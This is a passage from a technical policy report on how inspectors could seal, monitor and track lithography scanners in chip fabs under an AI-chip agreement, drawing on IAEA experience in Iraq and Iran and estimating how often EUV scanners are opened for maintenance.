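Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. The targets included two buildings at Karaj where Iran made centrifuge components and a building in Tehran where it made and tested advanced rotors, according to Trend. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran suspended cooperation by law. An agreement reached in Cairo that September would have set terms for inspections to resume, but Iran ended it in November. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026.

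According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026), the agency has had no access since February 2021 to the workshops where Iran makes, assembles and tests centrifuges. It therefore cannot provide any information on how many centrifuges Iran now has or whether Iran is still making them, and the cameras installed in December 2021 evidently did not change that.

The agency knows more about Iran's uranium because it was still inspecting the enrichment plants until June 2025. It estimates that on the day of the first attack Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched up to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. It had verified all except eight kilograms, but it cannot say where the uranium is now.

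In November 2026 Iran told the UN nuclear agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the United States was threatening further attacks. Inspectors have visited only one Iranian facility since June 2025, the Bushehr nuclear power plant, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026).

### How a fab would differ

Iraq accepted monitoring under sanctions after losing a war, and inspectors had a legal right to go anywhere at any time. Iran agreed to monitoring in its workshops in return for sanctions relief, and ended it with eight days' notice when the relief did not last. An agreement on AI chips would probably depend on consent, as in Iran. It might also need the cooperation of a private company with its own reasons to object.

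The number of machines does not look like a serious obstacle. The commission tagged more than 400 pieces of missile and chemical equipment in Iraq, comparable to the several hundred DUV scanners in China. A spokesman for the UN body that replaced it told RFE/RL that it had tagged thousands. But inspecting a scanner properly would take longer than checking the tag on a lathe.

These precedents help least with maintenance, because neither shows how to seal a machine that engineers keep opening while it is in production. In Iraq, tags identified whole machines and cameras recorded how people used them, so a mechanic could presumably open a machine without breaking a seal. The seals on the Karaj machines were informative because the machines were idle.

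Disputes over secrecy in both countries were mainly about national security, which Iraq cited when it refused to make some declarations. The Iran deal called for the IAEA to protect commercial and industrial secrets, but the workshops were not competing with other manufacturers for customers. A fab's owner would worry about competitors as well as foreign governments. A host that feared an attack or sabotage might also suspect the cameras, as Iran did.

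### What devices can still show after access ends

A sudden loss of pictures can be a warning. The commission's cameras in Iraq could send pictures to Baghdad, so the commission knew within days that machines had disappeared from view. The cameras at Karaj had no live link, and inspectors did not see the damage for 73 days. A live link from a fab would give earlier warning but also give the host more reason to worry about spying. Even with a link, inspectors could not tell from a dark picture whether the host was cheating, protecting its machines or dealing with a power cut.

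If inspectors are allowed back, intact seals can provide evidence for the whole time they were away. Stored recordings can do the same if the host hands over the complete set. A complete record is no longer possible at Karaj, even if Iran releases everything it has, because one camera's recordings are missing and there were no cameras for six months.

Tags would help inspectors rebuild an inventory of scanners, as they did in Iraq in 2002. But even with every scanner in place, the host might have used them to make AI chips while the inspectors were away. The chips could have left the building before the inspectors returned, so the inspectors would have to estimate how many had been made from other evidence, such as the fab's wafer purchases and electricity use.

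## How often is a lithography tool opened, and which parts come off?

Engineers probably open an EUV scanner between about 10 and 90 times a year, with 30 as a middle estimate. No published count of openings is known, so these numbers combine a few reported figures with many assumptions. Much of the known routine work is on the equipment that makes the light. The mirrors that form the image on the wafer probably need the least attention.

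### How light travels through an EUV scanner

An EUV scanner has parts on two floors. Its drive laser, a carbon dioxide laser of more than 20 kilowatts, typically stands in the sub-fab, the service floor below the cleanroom. Mirrors guide the infrared beam up through the floor to the source vessel, a vacuum chamber that supplies the scanner with light. Housings with safety interlocks usually enclose the laser and the whole beam path, according to *Light sources for high-volume manufacturing EUV lithography* (Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues, 2017).

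Inside the vessel, a droplet generator fires drops of molten tin, each about 30 micrometres wide, into the path of the laser. The latest commercial light sources use 60,000 drops a second, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. The laser's first pulse flattens each drop, and the second turns it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. The collector, a bowl-shaped mirror 65 centimetres across, focuses this light through a small opening into the rest of the scanner.

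The illuminator, a set of mirrors, shapes the light and directs it onto the mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer of the chip. The projection optics, another set of mirrors, project a smaller image of the mask onto the wafer. The mask stage and the wafer stage move the mask and the wafer in step during each exposure, and separate handlers load and unload them. The light has to travel through a near vacuum because almost every material absorbs it. The mirrors also absorb some, and Fomenkov, Brandt and colleagues calculate that only about 2 percent of the light survives ten reflections.

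### Which parts do engineers replace?

Tin causes much of the routine maintenance. The exploding drops leave vapour and fragments that can settle on the collector mirror and make it reflect less light. Hydrogen flowing past the mirror slows the tin and turns some of it into a gas that pumps can remove.

Collectors last much longer than they used to. *EUV Source for Lithography in HVM* (Fomenkov, 2019) reported a life of more than 100 billion pulses. At 50,000 pulses a second, that is 23 days of firing, so a scanner that never paused might have needed up to 16 collectors a year. *ASML H2 2021 EUV update at SPIE*, a forum summary of an ASML talk by Chen, reported that a collector lost 10 percent of its reflectivity after 200 billion pulses, or about 46 days of firing. That figure measures wear, not time to replacement. Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner* reports that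 ASML's current sources typically run for well over a year between collector swaps.

The swaps have also become quicker. Fomenkov gives 120 hours for the NXE:3300B, an early model, 50 hours for the NXE:3350B and 28 hours for the NXE:3400B. ASML redesigned the vessel for the NXE:3400C, introduced in 2019, with one door for the collector and another for general service, and gave a swap time of less than eight hours. ASML's repair times include diagnosis, access, replacement and recovery, so the door is open for only part of that time. Swaps on later models may be faster still, but no time for them appears to have been published.

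The droplet generator forces tin through a filter and a fine nozzle, and it has needed replacing more often than the collector. WikiChip Fuse's *SEMICON West 2019* (2019) reported that the generator's life had grown from around 100 hours in 2014 to more than 1,000 hours. A few months later, Fomenkov gave an average running time of more than 700 hours at customers' fabs. The higher figure may describe newer or better units. At 700 hours, a scanner that ran for 90 percent of the year would need about 11 replacements. Hummler (2024) reports in *High-power EUV light sources (>500w) for high throughput* that ASML improved the droplet generator again for the NXE:3800E, but no later figure for its life has been found.

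Engineers used to shut the source down to refill the tin, but the NXE:3400C has an automated tin supply that they can refill while the machine is running. The drive laser also needs service, which engineers can do without opening the source vessel because the laser is on the floor below. Its manufacturer, TRUMPF, has developed a version that should be simpler to maintain, according to EUV Litho's *2026 EUVL and Source Workshop Abstracts* (2026).

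The mask and wafer stages accelerate hard during every exposure. ASML has support engineers who specialise in positioning, which covers both stages and the table that holds the wafer. This suggests the stages need regular attention, but it does not show how often.

*EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023) describes a sensor in the wafer stage that measures distortions in the image, and devices that adjust the projection optics to compensate when the mirrors heat up. Engineers may therefore be able to correct many faults in the image without opening the optics. If so, a seal on that module might stay in place for years.

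### How does a DUV scanner differ?

A DUV immersion scanner also has an illuminator, a mask stage, projection optics and a wafer stage, but it focuses the light mainly with lenses and does not need a vacuum. Water fills the gap between the last lens and the wafer, which lets the machine print finer features than it could through air. An argon fluoride gas laser produces the light directly, so the scanner has no tin, droplet generator or collector.

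The laser wears out, so engineers have to renew its gas and occasionally replace the chamber where the light is made, along with some of its optics. The parts that supply and contain the water also need cleaning and replacement. The main lens assembly probably stays closed for long periods, like the projection mirrors in an EUV machine.

WikiChip Fuse put the availability of DUV machines at about 95 percent in 2019. At the time, availability was around 70 percent for the worst fifth of EUV machines and approaching 85 percent for the best fifth. DUV machines evidently lost less time to maintenance and faults, but it is unclear whether they had fewer stops, shorter stops or both.

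### Why don't hours down equal openings?

A scanner's availability is the share of time it can work, whereas the IAEA's figure for its own equipment is a share of uses. The most recent scanner figures are for ASML's high-NA machines, newer EUV scanners whose optics take in light from a wider angle and print finer features. ASML told Reuters in February 2026 that these machines were available about 80 percent of the time. They cost roughly $400 million each, twice as much as the original EUV machines, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-ASML says next-gen EUV tools ready to mass-produce chips* (2026).

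By July the figure had risen to 84 percent, and ASML was aiming for 90 percent in the fourth quarter and 93 percent in the longer term (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*). Only ten machines at four customers were running then, so a few long repairs could have moved the average. At least some of the machines were not experimental, since ASML (2026) reports that Intel already uses high-NA scanners in high-volume production.

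A year has 8,760 hours, so the time a machine is down is:

hours down per year = (1 − availability) × 8,760

A scanner is down for 1,402 hours a year at 84 percent availability, 876 hours at 90 percent, and 613 hours at 93 percent.

None of these totals gives the number of openings. 876 hours is enough for seven stops of 120 hours each, the length of a collector swap on the NXE:3300B, or 109 stops of eight hours each. Engineers spend some of the time diagnosing a fault, waiting for parts, restoring the vacuum or recalibrating the machine with its covers closed. But they may also open several covers during one stop to do other jobs while the machine is idle.

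The published figures may leave out some openings. The availability data Fomenkov presented for the NXE:3400B excluded upgrades and repairs to the machine's configuration. If the figures for 2026 do the same, that work would add to the hours above.

Downtime also varies widely between machines. In mid-2021 the availability of EUV scanners ranged from 75 to 95 percent, according to Chen, which is equivalent to between 438 and 2,190 hours of downtime a year. New machines probably need the most work. Even after a customer has accepted a high-NA scanner, it may be down for relatively long periods for adjustments or repairs (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML's high-NA EUV tech shifts from R&D to production qualification phase*). ASML is now trying to reduce both planned downtime and unusually long interruptions. Shortening the long interruptions would raise availability but might hardly change how often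 the machines are opened.

### Planned service, faults, upgrades and remote fixes

Planned service would be the easiest kind of opening for an inspectorate to handle. ASML schedules it with the customer and uses data from the machine to predict which parts are about to fail, so the host could notify the inspectorate and an inspector could attend.

Faults occur with little or no warning. ASML's support teams work around the clock, and each morning the night team hands over a report on the previous 12 hours. Unless an inspector lived near the fab, the host would have to leave the scanner idle until one arrived or open it unobserved.

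Upgrades matter most for the claim that nobody has modified a machine, and they are a routine part of ASML's business. Dassen (2024), in *Business model and capital allocation strategy*, told investors that ASML designs its machines so that customers can improve their performance after installation. Combined sales of service and upgrades grew from €3.7 billion in 2020 to about €6.2 billion in 2024. In the first half of 2025, ASML completed most of the productivity upgrades on NXE:3800E scanners already in fabs, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2025).

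An upgrade can look like a routine replacement. Maas and colleagues report that an NXE:3600D with a more reflective collector processed 185 wafers an hour at ASML, compared with a specification of 160. A host might be able to fit such a collector during a normal swap and raise the scanner's output by up to 16 percent. The inspectorate would need a tag showing which version of the collector the host had installed.

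Honest repairs can also change a machine. When ASML redesigns a part, it can replace the old ones at once or wait until each one fails. Neefs, Lamghari-Idrissi and colleagues (2023), in *Component Redesigns and the Impact of Their Implementation Policy*, modelled both approaches for a component that ASML had upgraded. They found that waiting was generally better, and that reworking the old parts to the new design was better than scrapping them. Under this policy, a repair leaves the scanner with a newer part, and the old one may become an upgraded spare for another machine. An inspectorate would have to keep its list of approved parts up to date and track those parts between machines.

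Some problems do not require opening the scanner. ASML's machines have more than 100,000 sensors and moving devices that produce data, which specialists can study remotely while their colleagues work on site. If the cause is a setting or a software error, engineers may be able to correct it with all the covers closed. These fixes add to downtime but not to the number of openings.

### Who does the work, and what does a delay cost?

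Chipmakers often pay ASML to maintain their scanners. Its first-line engineers work at the fab, and module specialists handle the problems those engineers cannot solve. ASML says local teams resolve about 95 percent of issues. The company has around 10,000 customer support employees and meets more than 99 percent of requests for parts within 24 hours, partly by storing spares close to its customers. An inspectorate that wanted to track modules would need to take those stores into account.

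ASML's service records could give inspectors an account, independent of the fab's owner, of each opening. They would be less useful if the owner's engineers had done the work. ASML trains customers' engineers to troubleshoot and maintain its machines, so the owner would not always have to call the company.

The usual estimate of the cost of downtime is €72,000 an hour. Neefs and colleagues cite it in their 2023 paper, but it comes from a 2014 ASML document, written before chipmakers used EUV scanners in high-volume production. It is an average for lithography machines, not a figure for the newest ones. According to ASML's customer support page, a stopped machine can cost up to "thousands of euros per minute", so the upper end would be at least €120,000 an hour.

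Chipmakers design modern fabs around their lithography machines, which limit how fast the whole plant can work. A manufacturer may need up to 27 days to recover from 24 hours of downtime, according to earlier research that Neefs and colleagues cite.

If waiting for an inspector added half an hour to each of 30 openings a year, the delay would cost about €1.1 million per scanner at the 2014 rate. A four-hour wait each time would cost €8.6 million. The cost would be lower if the inspector could check the seals while the machine was already down for other work.

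### How many openings are there in a year?

The estimate below is for one EUV scanner, including its drive laser. It counts each maintenance visit in which engineers open a sealed cover or replace a sealed module. A visit in which they open three covers counts once, although it might break three seals. The droplet generator figures are for a scanner assumed to run 90 percent of the year, or 7,884 hours.

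| Reason for opening | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collector swap | 1 | 1 | 2 | Low and middle: reported interval of well over a year, rounded up to one swap. High: assumed |
| Droplet generator replacement | 2 | 4 | 11 | Low and middle: assumed lives of 4,000 and 2,000 hours. High: 700 hours, measured in the field in 2019 |
| Other planned service | 4 | 12 | 26 | Assumed: quarterly, monthly or fortnightly |
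| Faults that require an opening | 4 | 12 | 52 | Assumed: quarterly, monthly or weekly |
| Upgrades | 0 | 1 | 2 | Assumed |
| Total | 11 | 30 | 93 | |

The result depends mostly on assumptions, because 24 of the 30 openings in the middle estimate are for faults and other planned service, for which there are no published rates. An inspectorate could presumably replace these guesses with counts from ASML's service logs.

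The scanner's availability provides only a loose check on these estimates. At 93 percent availability, the low estimate would mean an average of 56 hours of downtime per opening. The middle estimate would mean 29 hours at 90 percent, and the high estimate would mean 15 hours at 84 percent. Published repair times range from under eight hours to several days, so all three estimates are possible.

On the middle estimate, engineers would open a scanner every 12 days on average. Even on the low estimate, they would open it about once a month, while most IAEA seals stay in place for months or years. If a fab had 20 EUV scanners, the middle estimate would mean 600 openings a year, or more than one and a half a day. By comparison, planners expect one sealing job a day at Sweden's spent-fuel repository.

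A DUV scanner with 95 percent availability would be down 438 hours a year. If it too were opened once for every 29 hours of downtime, engineers would open it about 15 times a year. This estimate is less reliable than the EUV one because it combines a 2019 availability figure with a ratio from a different kind of machine.

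## What can be sealed on a tool that is regularly taken apart?

If an inspectorate sealed every cover of a working EUV scanner, opening any cover would break a seal. The inspectorate could avoid many of these breaks by sealing only certain modules, the connections the machine needs, or the room around it. Each option would support different claims and leave the host different ways to cheat.

The IAEA sometimes seals a piece of equipment rather than a container or a room. A photograph in Wagman's *Field verifiable passive seals* shows an inspector sealing a valve at a New York reprocessing plant in 1967.

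### Where could inspectors draw the boundary?

The table compares four boundaries for one EUV scanner. The range for the whole machine comes from the earlier estimate of openings, and the other frequencies are assumptions.

| Sealed boundary | Claims it could support | Legitimate breaks per year | What a violator could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole machine | Present, unmodified and no modules taken, but only between openings; also idle, if a seal covers the wafer port | 11 to 93 | Change the software; run the machine if the wafer port is open |
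| Rarely opened modules | These modules are present and unmodified | Less than 1 | Run the machine; upgrade or divert other modules |
| Connections | Present (floor fastenings); idle (laser, power or wafer port) | 0 to 4 | Change the machine or take parts from it |
| Room or bay | Present; no large modules taken | Several a day around a working machine | Run or change the machine inside the room |

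Seals on every cover would support the most claims, but they would not detect someone who got into the machine another way. An EUV scanner has parts on two floors, so the sealed enclosure would have to include the drive laser and its beam path as well as the machine in the cleanroom. Inspectors would have to confirm that nobody could get in through an unsealed panel. This is difficult even for spent nuclear fuel casks. Sandia National Laboratories' *Developing Design Criteria for Safeguards Seals for Spent Fuel Transportation Casks* (2018) warns that seals on the outside of existing casks might not give enough assurance, and examines how designers could build seals in. ASML could perhaps do the same in new scanners, but fabs already have hundreds of machines without built-in seals.

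The vacuum inside an EUV scanner might serve as an extra seal. *Maintaining Continuity of Knowledge on Nuclear Waste Destined for Geological Repositories* (Haddal, Finch et al., 2018) describes how this works for plutonium waste on its way to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository in New Mexico. Staff pump the air out of each shipping container and measure the vacuum before it leaves and when it arrives. If the vacuum has held, that is evidence that nobody opened the container, because no known facility on the route could have restored the vacuum. A fab can restore the vacuum in its own scanners, so inspectors would need a continuous record of the pressure instead of two readings. Even then, they would learn only that someone had let air in, not why.

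Sealing only the modules that engineers rarely open would interrupt far less work. The projection optics are the obvious candidate because they probably stay closed for years and the scanner cannot print fine patterns without them. A seal between the optics and the frame would also help show that the scanner was still there. A host that moved the rest of the machine to a secret fab would have to find another set of optics.

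The host could still run the scanner as much as it liked, or fit a more reflective collector to raise its output. A secret fab would need a steady supply of the parts that wear out, such as collectors and droplet generators. No seal can stay on those parts for long, so inspectors would have to tag and track them instead.

If the host has declared a scanner idle, inspectors could seal a connection it needs to run and leave most of the covers unsealed. In an EUV scanner, the drive laser is probably the best choice because it stands on a separate floor and the rest of the machine could stay powered. Inspectors could seal the laser's power switch in the off position, or fix and seal a metal plate across the beam path. To run the scanner without breaking the seal, the host would have to power the laser another way, bring in a second laser or bypass the plate. Inspectors would therefore need to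 check the whole path from the power supply to the source vessel. A similar approach might work for a DUV scanner, which also depends on a laser.

The connections of a working scanner have to stay open, so inspectors could only measure what passed through them. Haddal, Blair and Finch, in *International Nuclear Safeguards and Sandia National Laboratories (SNL)*, describe a device that might help by splitting the signal from an operator's instrument close to the sensor and sending the inspectorate a trusted copy. The operator can also be confident that nothing sensitive goes with it. The device has completed a field trial at a working nuclear facility. In a fab, it might copy the readings of a power meter or a wafer counter, and a seal could protect the point where the signal splits.

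Seals on the doors of a working bay would be useless because people go in and out all day. Haddal, Finch and colleagues advise against sealing the underground rooms at WIPP while staff are still filling them, because applying, checking and removing the seals would take too much work. They consider it more efficient to monitor the four shafts that lead to the surface. A fab presumably has few exits large enough for a scanner, and cameras or laser curtains could cover those, including any on the floor below the cleanroom.

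Small modules would be harder to catch. A droplet generator could leave a fab in a crate of ordinary parts, much as someone might hide a waste container in a load of mined rock leaving a nuclear repository. Inspectors at the repository can look for radiation, but a droplet generator gives off none.

### What care does an idle scanner need?

A mothballed scanner can stay shut, so inspectors could treat it much like a cask in storage. They could seal all its covers, its wafer port and its laser supply, and return months later. The main uncertainty is how much maintenance the machine would need in the meantime. We found no published procedure for storing an EUV scanner, so we inferred the needs described here from how the machine works.

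The mirrors have to stay clean, which probably means keeping the chambers under vacuum or filling them with a clean, dry gas. The droplet generator holds molten tin, which would solidify if the host turned off the heat. Engineers might prefer to remove the generator first to protect its fine nozzle. They would also have to drain the cooling water or keep it circulating.

If the pumps, gas supplies and chillers stood outside the sealed covers, technicians could service them without breaking a seal. The host might still occasionally ask to look inside, and it could exaggerate the need for access. The parties could reduce that risk by agreeing on a maintenance schedule with ASML before inspectors sealed the machine.

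Inspectors could also require the host to remove the collector and the droplet generator and store them under seal in another building. A cheating host would then need both undeclared spares and a way past the seals on the scanner. This resembles the IAEA's use of two devices for nuclear material that is hard to reach. According to Haddal and colleagues, both devices have to give a good result, so a fault in either breaks continuity of knowledge.

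Seals that can run for years without attention would suit an idle scanner. Haddal, Blair and Finch describe a wireless electronic seal, the Remotely Monitored Sealing Array, whose battery lasts up to five years. Sandia designed it for large groups of spent-fuel containers, but sealing a group of idle scanners would be a similar task.

### Who would open and refit the seals?

The parties would need a routine for opening a working scanner. An inspector could attend each opening, the host's engineers could remove and replace the seals themselves, or a camera could record the scanner while it is unsealed.

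An inspector who attended each opening could check the old seal, watch the work and fit a new seal, but staffing this would be difficult. A fab with 20 EUV scanners would have an estimated 600 openings a year. If these came at random and each took eight hours, about four in ten would begin while another was still under way. Covering two openings at once, day and night, would take about ten inspectors if each worked 1,700 hours a year.

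Letting engineers handle the seals would save most of that effort. *Application or Removal of Safeguards Seals by Facility Operators* (Walford, Sonnier and colleagues, 1990) describes how this could be done safely for shipments of nuclear material. The procedure depends on an electronic seal's log, which an inspector later compares with the times the operator declared.

That record can be accurate and still mislead. Walford and colleagues describe a trick with two identical casks. The operator pretends to unseal a dummy cask in view of the camera, while helpers remove the seal from the real cask somewhere else. They then slip that seal into the scene. The log and the pictures agree, but the pictures show the wrong cask. A host with a row of identical scanners would have the same opportunity.

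The paper offers two remedies. The operator could connect the seal to the camera before removing it, so that the pictures show the seal's identity, the time and the moment of opening. The connection would have to work only for a seal in the camera's view. Alternatively, an inspector could attach a separate tag that stays on the cask after the seal comes off. In both cases, the unsealed cask has to stay under surveillance until an inspector has checked the seal, the cask and its contents.

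When an operator applies a seal, an inspector has to check that it is on correctly before anyone removes it. This condition would be hard to meet in a fab. Suppose engineers had to open a scanner 30 times a year, at random times, and an inspector visited once a week. After about a quarter of the openings, the engineers would need to open the scanner again before the inspector had checked the new seal. With daily visits, the share would fall to about 4 percent.

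According to Haddal, Finch and colleagues, the IAEA has let operators handle seals at only one end of a shipment because, if it checked at neither end, it could not tell whether the operator had used the seal ineffectively or fraudulently. A repair would be a harder case than a shipment because the host would control the opening, the work and the closing.

For Sweden's planned repository, Sandia National Laboratories proposed a seal that operators could apply and remove themselves. In *Containment & Surveillance and Canister ID Applied to the Final Disposal*, Finch, Chernikova and colleagues consider this almost certainly necessary for transport casks. The seal would have to be very reliable because nobody can recheck a canister once it is buried. A scanner remains accessible, so the inspectorate could recover from a failed seal by repeating its first check, although that would be expensive.

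A fab can draw some design requirements from the Swedish research, but no operating experience. In August 2025 the IAEA reported that construction of the encapsulation plant, where operators would pack the fuel into canisters, was not expected to begin until 2028.

Finch and colleagues also describe an adhesive seal for jobs of 24 hours or less, which deforms if someone peels it off. Engineers could put one across a temporary cover if a shift ended while the scanner was partly taken apart, provided the adhesive was acceptable in a cleanroom.

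A camera would rarely be enough by itself. An engineer leaning into the source vessel would block the view, and the host might refuse to let the camera see inside. The camera would be more useful for checking the engineers' account of which door they opened, what they took out and what they put in. The most practical routine is probably for engineers to handle electronic seals in front of a camera, while inspectors attend upgrades and a random sample of other openings.

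### How would a collector swap work?

We found no published procedure for sealing a scanner during a collector swap. We adapted the one below from the rules for nuclear shipments, for a scanner such as the NXE:3400C, which has separate doors for the collector and for general service. It assumes that engineers do the work without an inspector, that each door has an electronic seal, and that a camera faces both doors.

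1. The host gives notice a few days ahead. It names the scanner, the old and new collectors and the expected duration, which should be less than eight hours on this model. The inspectorate checks that the new collector is an approved version.
2. An engineer examines the seal and connects it to the camera. The inspectorate reads the seal's log, remotely if the host allows, and looks for openings that nobody declared. The pictures also have to show a tag on the scanner's frame, or the host could stage the job at an identical machine nearby.
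3. The engineers open the door and take out the old collector. Continuity of knowledge is most at risk here. Through the gap the mirror leaves, engineers might be able to reach other parts of the source vessel. An intact seal on the service door would not rule that out, but intact seals on the projection optics would show that nobody had opened that module.
4. The engineers read the tags on both collectors and compare them with the notice. Staff who send waste to WIPP do something similar when they match every visible container label to the shipping papers. The comparison would be misleading if someone had moved a tag from one mirror to another, or had put a different mirror in a tagged frame.
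5. They pack the old collector in a container, seal it and take it to an agreed store. On the next visit, an inspector checks all the containers that have accumulated there, and the engineers can then unseal them or send them away. The IAEA has proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear items. Somebody also has to measure the mirror's reflectivity, because the host might have reported a good collector as worn out.
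6. The engineers fit the new collector, close the door and refit the seal. If they thread the fibre carelessly, or on purpose, around something that does not hold the door shut, the seal will still record a closed loop. An inspector therefore has to look at it before the next opening.
7. The inspectorate reconciles the notice, the seal's log, the pictures, the tag readings and ASML's service report. If the door was open for four hours longer than the reported work required, the host has to explain why.

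The inspectorate also has to account for every collector at the fab:

collectors at the last check + deliveries − returns − units destroyed = collectors installed + collectors in store

For example, a fab that had 23 collectors at the last check, received 22 and returned 20 should now have 25. If it has 20 scanners with one collector each, inspectors should find five in the store. If they find only four, the missing one may be in an undeclared scanner.

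The parties would need to decide in advance what to do if a step failed, for example if the camera stopped for an hour while the collector was out. At WIPP, staff would set aside a drum whose contents were in doubt, under seal or surveillance, until the IAEA could measure it again. A fab could do the same with the old collector, but keeping the scanner idle would be expensive. The inspectorate might let the scanner run and examine the source vessel at the next planned opening. Until then, the inspectorate could not vouch for the vessel, but it could still rely on what it knew about other modules whose seals were intact.

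Even if every step succeeded, the inspectorate would know only which collector went in and how long the door was open. It would still have to rely on the camera or the engineers' word for assurance that nobody had changed anything else in the vessel.

### How would inspectors track modules after removal?

Inspectors call the record of an item's movements its chain of custody. According to NTI's *Chain of Custody, Tags, Seals & Tamper-Indicating Enclosures*, keeping one includes establishing that an item is authentic, tracking it between facilities and confirming that nobody has altered it. A tag helps mainly with identity and tracking, because someone could change a module without touching its tag.

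A collector would be awkward to tag because nothing can cover its reflecting surface, and the rest of it sits in a vessel full of hydrogen and tin vapour. Sweden and Finland have a comparable problem with their spent-fuel canisters, because engraving the outside could start corrosion. Finch and colleagues therefore describe ways of marking the inside, such as milling a pattern into the inner surface of the lid. An ultrasonic reader could scan the pattern in about five minutes, but when they wrote, the method had been demonstrated only in a laboratory.

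They also considered identifying canisters by properties such as weight or temperature, but these might not vary enough, because an operator would try to load most canisters in much the same way. ASML presumably makes each version of a module to tight specifications, so weight would probably not distinguish one collector from another either.

A reflective particle tag might suit the frame of a module or its transport case. The tag is a clear adhesive with mineral flakes scattered randomly through it, and a special reader records the flakes' pattern. Finch and colleagues described the tag as easy to use but still a prototype, and were unsure how long it would last.

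Refurbished modules would complicate the record because they might return to a different scanner or fab. An upgrade would not change a module's tag, so the record would also need to include the module's version. If a workshop replaced the part that carried the tag, somebody would have to attach a new tag and link its entry to the old one.

It would be simpler for the inspectorate to close a module's record when it left the fab, and treat whatever came back as new, than to send people to follow modules through ASML's workshops. Inspectors would then identify each delivery at the fab and check its version before engineers installed it. But a module could disappear on the way, and to detect that, someone would have to compare ASML's shipping records with the fab's receipts.

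### What about emergency repairs at night?

If faults are equally likely at any hour and inspectors work 40 of the week's 168 hours, about three-quarters of faults will happen when no inspector is on duty. On the middle estimate, each scanner would need about nine such repairs a year. A four-hour wait for an inspector would cost about €288,000 at the 2014 rate, so most hosts would probably insist on starting repairs without one.

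In exceptional circumstances, an operator who would normally wait for an inspector may have to break the seal. Walford and colleagues leave out this case, so the shipment procedure does not settle what should happen.

An agreement could let engineers open the scanner immediately if they sent notice at once, kept the seal and the camera running, and held every removed part on site until an inspector had seen it. If the repair destroyed a seal, they could replace it with a spare from a numbered set the inspectorate had left with them. Inspectors would count the spares at each visit.

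A host could also invent an emergency as a reason to open the machine. Inspectors could ask for the scanner's sensor data from before the opening to check for a fault, although the host and ASML might consider some of that data secret. They could also compare the number of night repairs with that at similar fabs. A host might get around the sensor check by damaging a cheap part to cause a real fault, but if it did this often, its repair rate would stand out.

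## Can the devices sit in a cleanroom without harming production or exposing secrets?

Seals and cameras on the outside of a scanner would probably do little harm to production if the fab tested them first and nobody cut a seal near an open machine. Protecting secrets would be harder, because a camera with a good enough view to catch a violation can usually also see something the host wants to hide.

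### How clean is the air in a fab?

A cleanroom is a room built and operated to control the number of particles in its air. The ISO standard *Cleanrooms and associated controlled environments* (2015) defines nine classes, of which Class 1 is the cleanest. The table gives the maximum number of particles per cubic metre for four of these classes. Each limit applies to the total number of particles of the stated size or larger.

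| ISO class | 0.1 micrometres | 0.5 micrometres | 5 micrometres |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | None set | None set |
| 3 | 1,000 | 35 | None set |
| 5 | 100,000 | 3,520 | None set |
| 7 | None set | 352,000 | 2,930 |

*Inside the insanely clean, precise world of high-tech manufacturing* (Zatezalo, 2020) reports that ASML builds its scanners in Dutch cleanrooms that meet Class 1. For comparison, NASA assembled the James Webb Space Telescope in Class 7 air, which is less clean. A chipmaker may keep the area around a working scanner at a different class from ASML's factories, partly because wafers usually travel between machines in closed pods. The parties would therefore have to agree on cleanliness limits for each fab.

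How much a seal's particles matter depends heavily on the cleanroom's class. Suppose, for illustration, that cutting a seal's wire released a million particles of 0.1 micrometres or more. Spread evenly through a bay of 1,000 cubic metres, they would use up the whole Class 3 limit but only 1 percent of the Class 5 limit. In practice, they would be concentrated around the cut until the ventilation carried them away, so where the technician stood would probably matter more than the total number of particles.

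The fab's routine tests could easily miss such a burst of particles. Operators typically check a room's cleanliness class once a year, and the sampling method is designed to give 95 percent confidence that at least 90 percent of the area complies. The classes also don't cover particles larger than 5 micrometres, for which ISO has a separate measure, so a room could keep its rating even if fragments of seal wire fell on the floor. A trial would need a particle counter next to the scanner while technicians fitted and removed the seals.

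### What would a seal leave behind?

Large particles settle quickly and contaminate surfaces, while the smallest can stay in the air for a long time (Thermo Fisher's *Monitoring cleanroom particles*). Pieces of a cut wire would probably land on the floor or on the scanner's covers, and an engineer could then carry them into the machine on a glove.

The IAEA's metal cap seal looks like a poor choice because an inspector has to cut its wire, and the cap contains copper, which can ruin transistors if it reaches bare silicon. An electronic seal with a fibre loop that technicians can unplug would avoid the cutting. The plug would still rub a little each time, and Fraunhofer IPA (2026), a German institute that tests equipment for cleanrooms, identifies rubbing and wear as the main cause of particle release from parts in a vacuum. The COBRA seal cuts some of its own plastic fibres as it closes.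 Its body might trap most of the debris, but a fab would want to measure that.

Adhesives and plastics can also give off vapours, and even traces of some vapours can disrupt chip production. In the 1990s, chipmakers adopted new resists, the light-sensitive coatings that record the pattern on a wafer. Light creates an acid in these coatings, and traces of ammonia in the cleanroom air neutralised it and spoiled the printed lines. Later, the laser light in DUV scanners turned sulphur compounds in the air into tiny crystals on masks and lenses. IEEE's *The International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2023) describes both problems and reports that the air around lithography machines typically has to meet limits of a few parts per billion for acids, bases, some organic vapours and compounds containing silicon. The machines' manufacturers usually set these limits.

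In a closed bay of 1,000 cubic metres, one part per billion is about 0.7 milligrams of ammonia, or about 4 milligrams of a heavier vapour with a molecular mass of 100. A single label is unlikely to release that much before the ventilation dilutes it. A label next to a scanner's air intake could be a bigger problem, especially over a long time. IEEE notes that most of the damage depends on the dose, which is concentration multiplied by exposure time. An inspectorate could reduce the risk by heating the parts before delivery to drive off vapour and keeping adhesives away from intakes.

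Suppliers sell labels and tapes made for cleanrooms, but these usually have to come off without leaving a trace. A tamper-evident label has to show that it was removed, and many leave residue or torn film when peeled. A fab would need one that changed visibly but stayed in one piece. The IAEA's adhesive seal might nearly meet that need, but only for jobs of up to 24 hours.

### The outer panels and the inside of the machine

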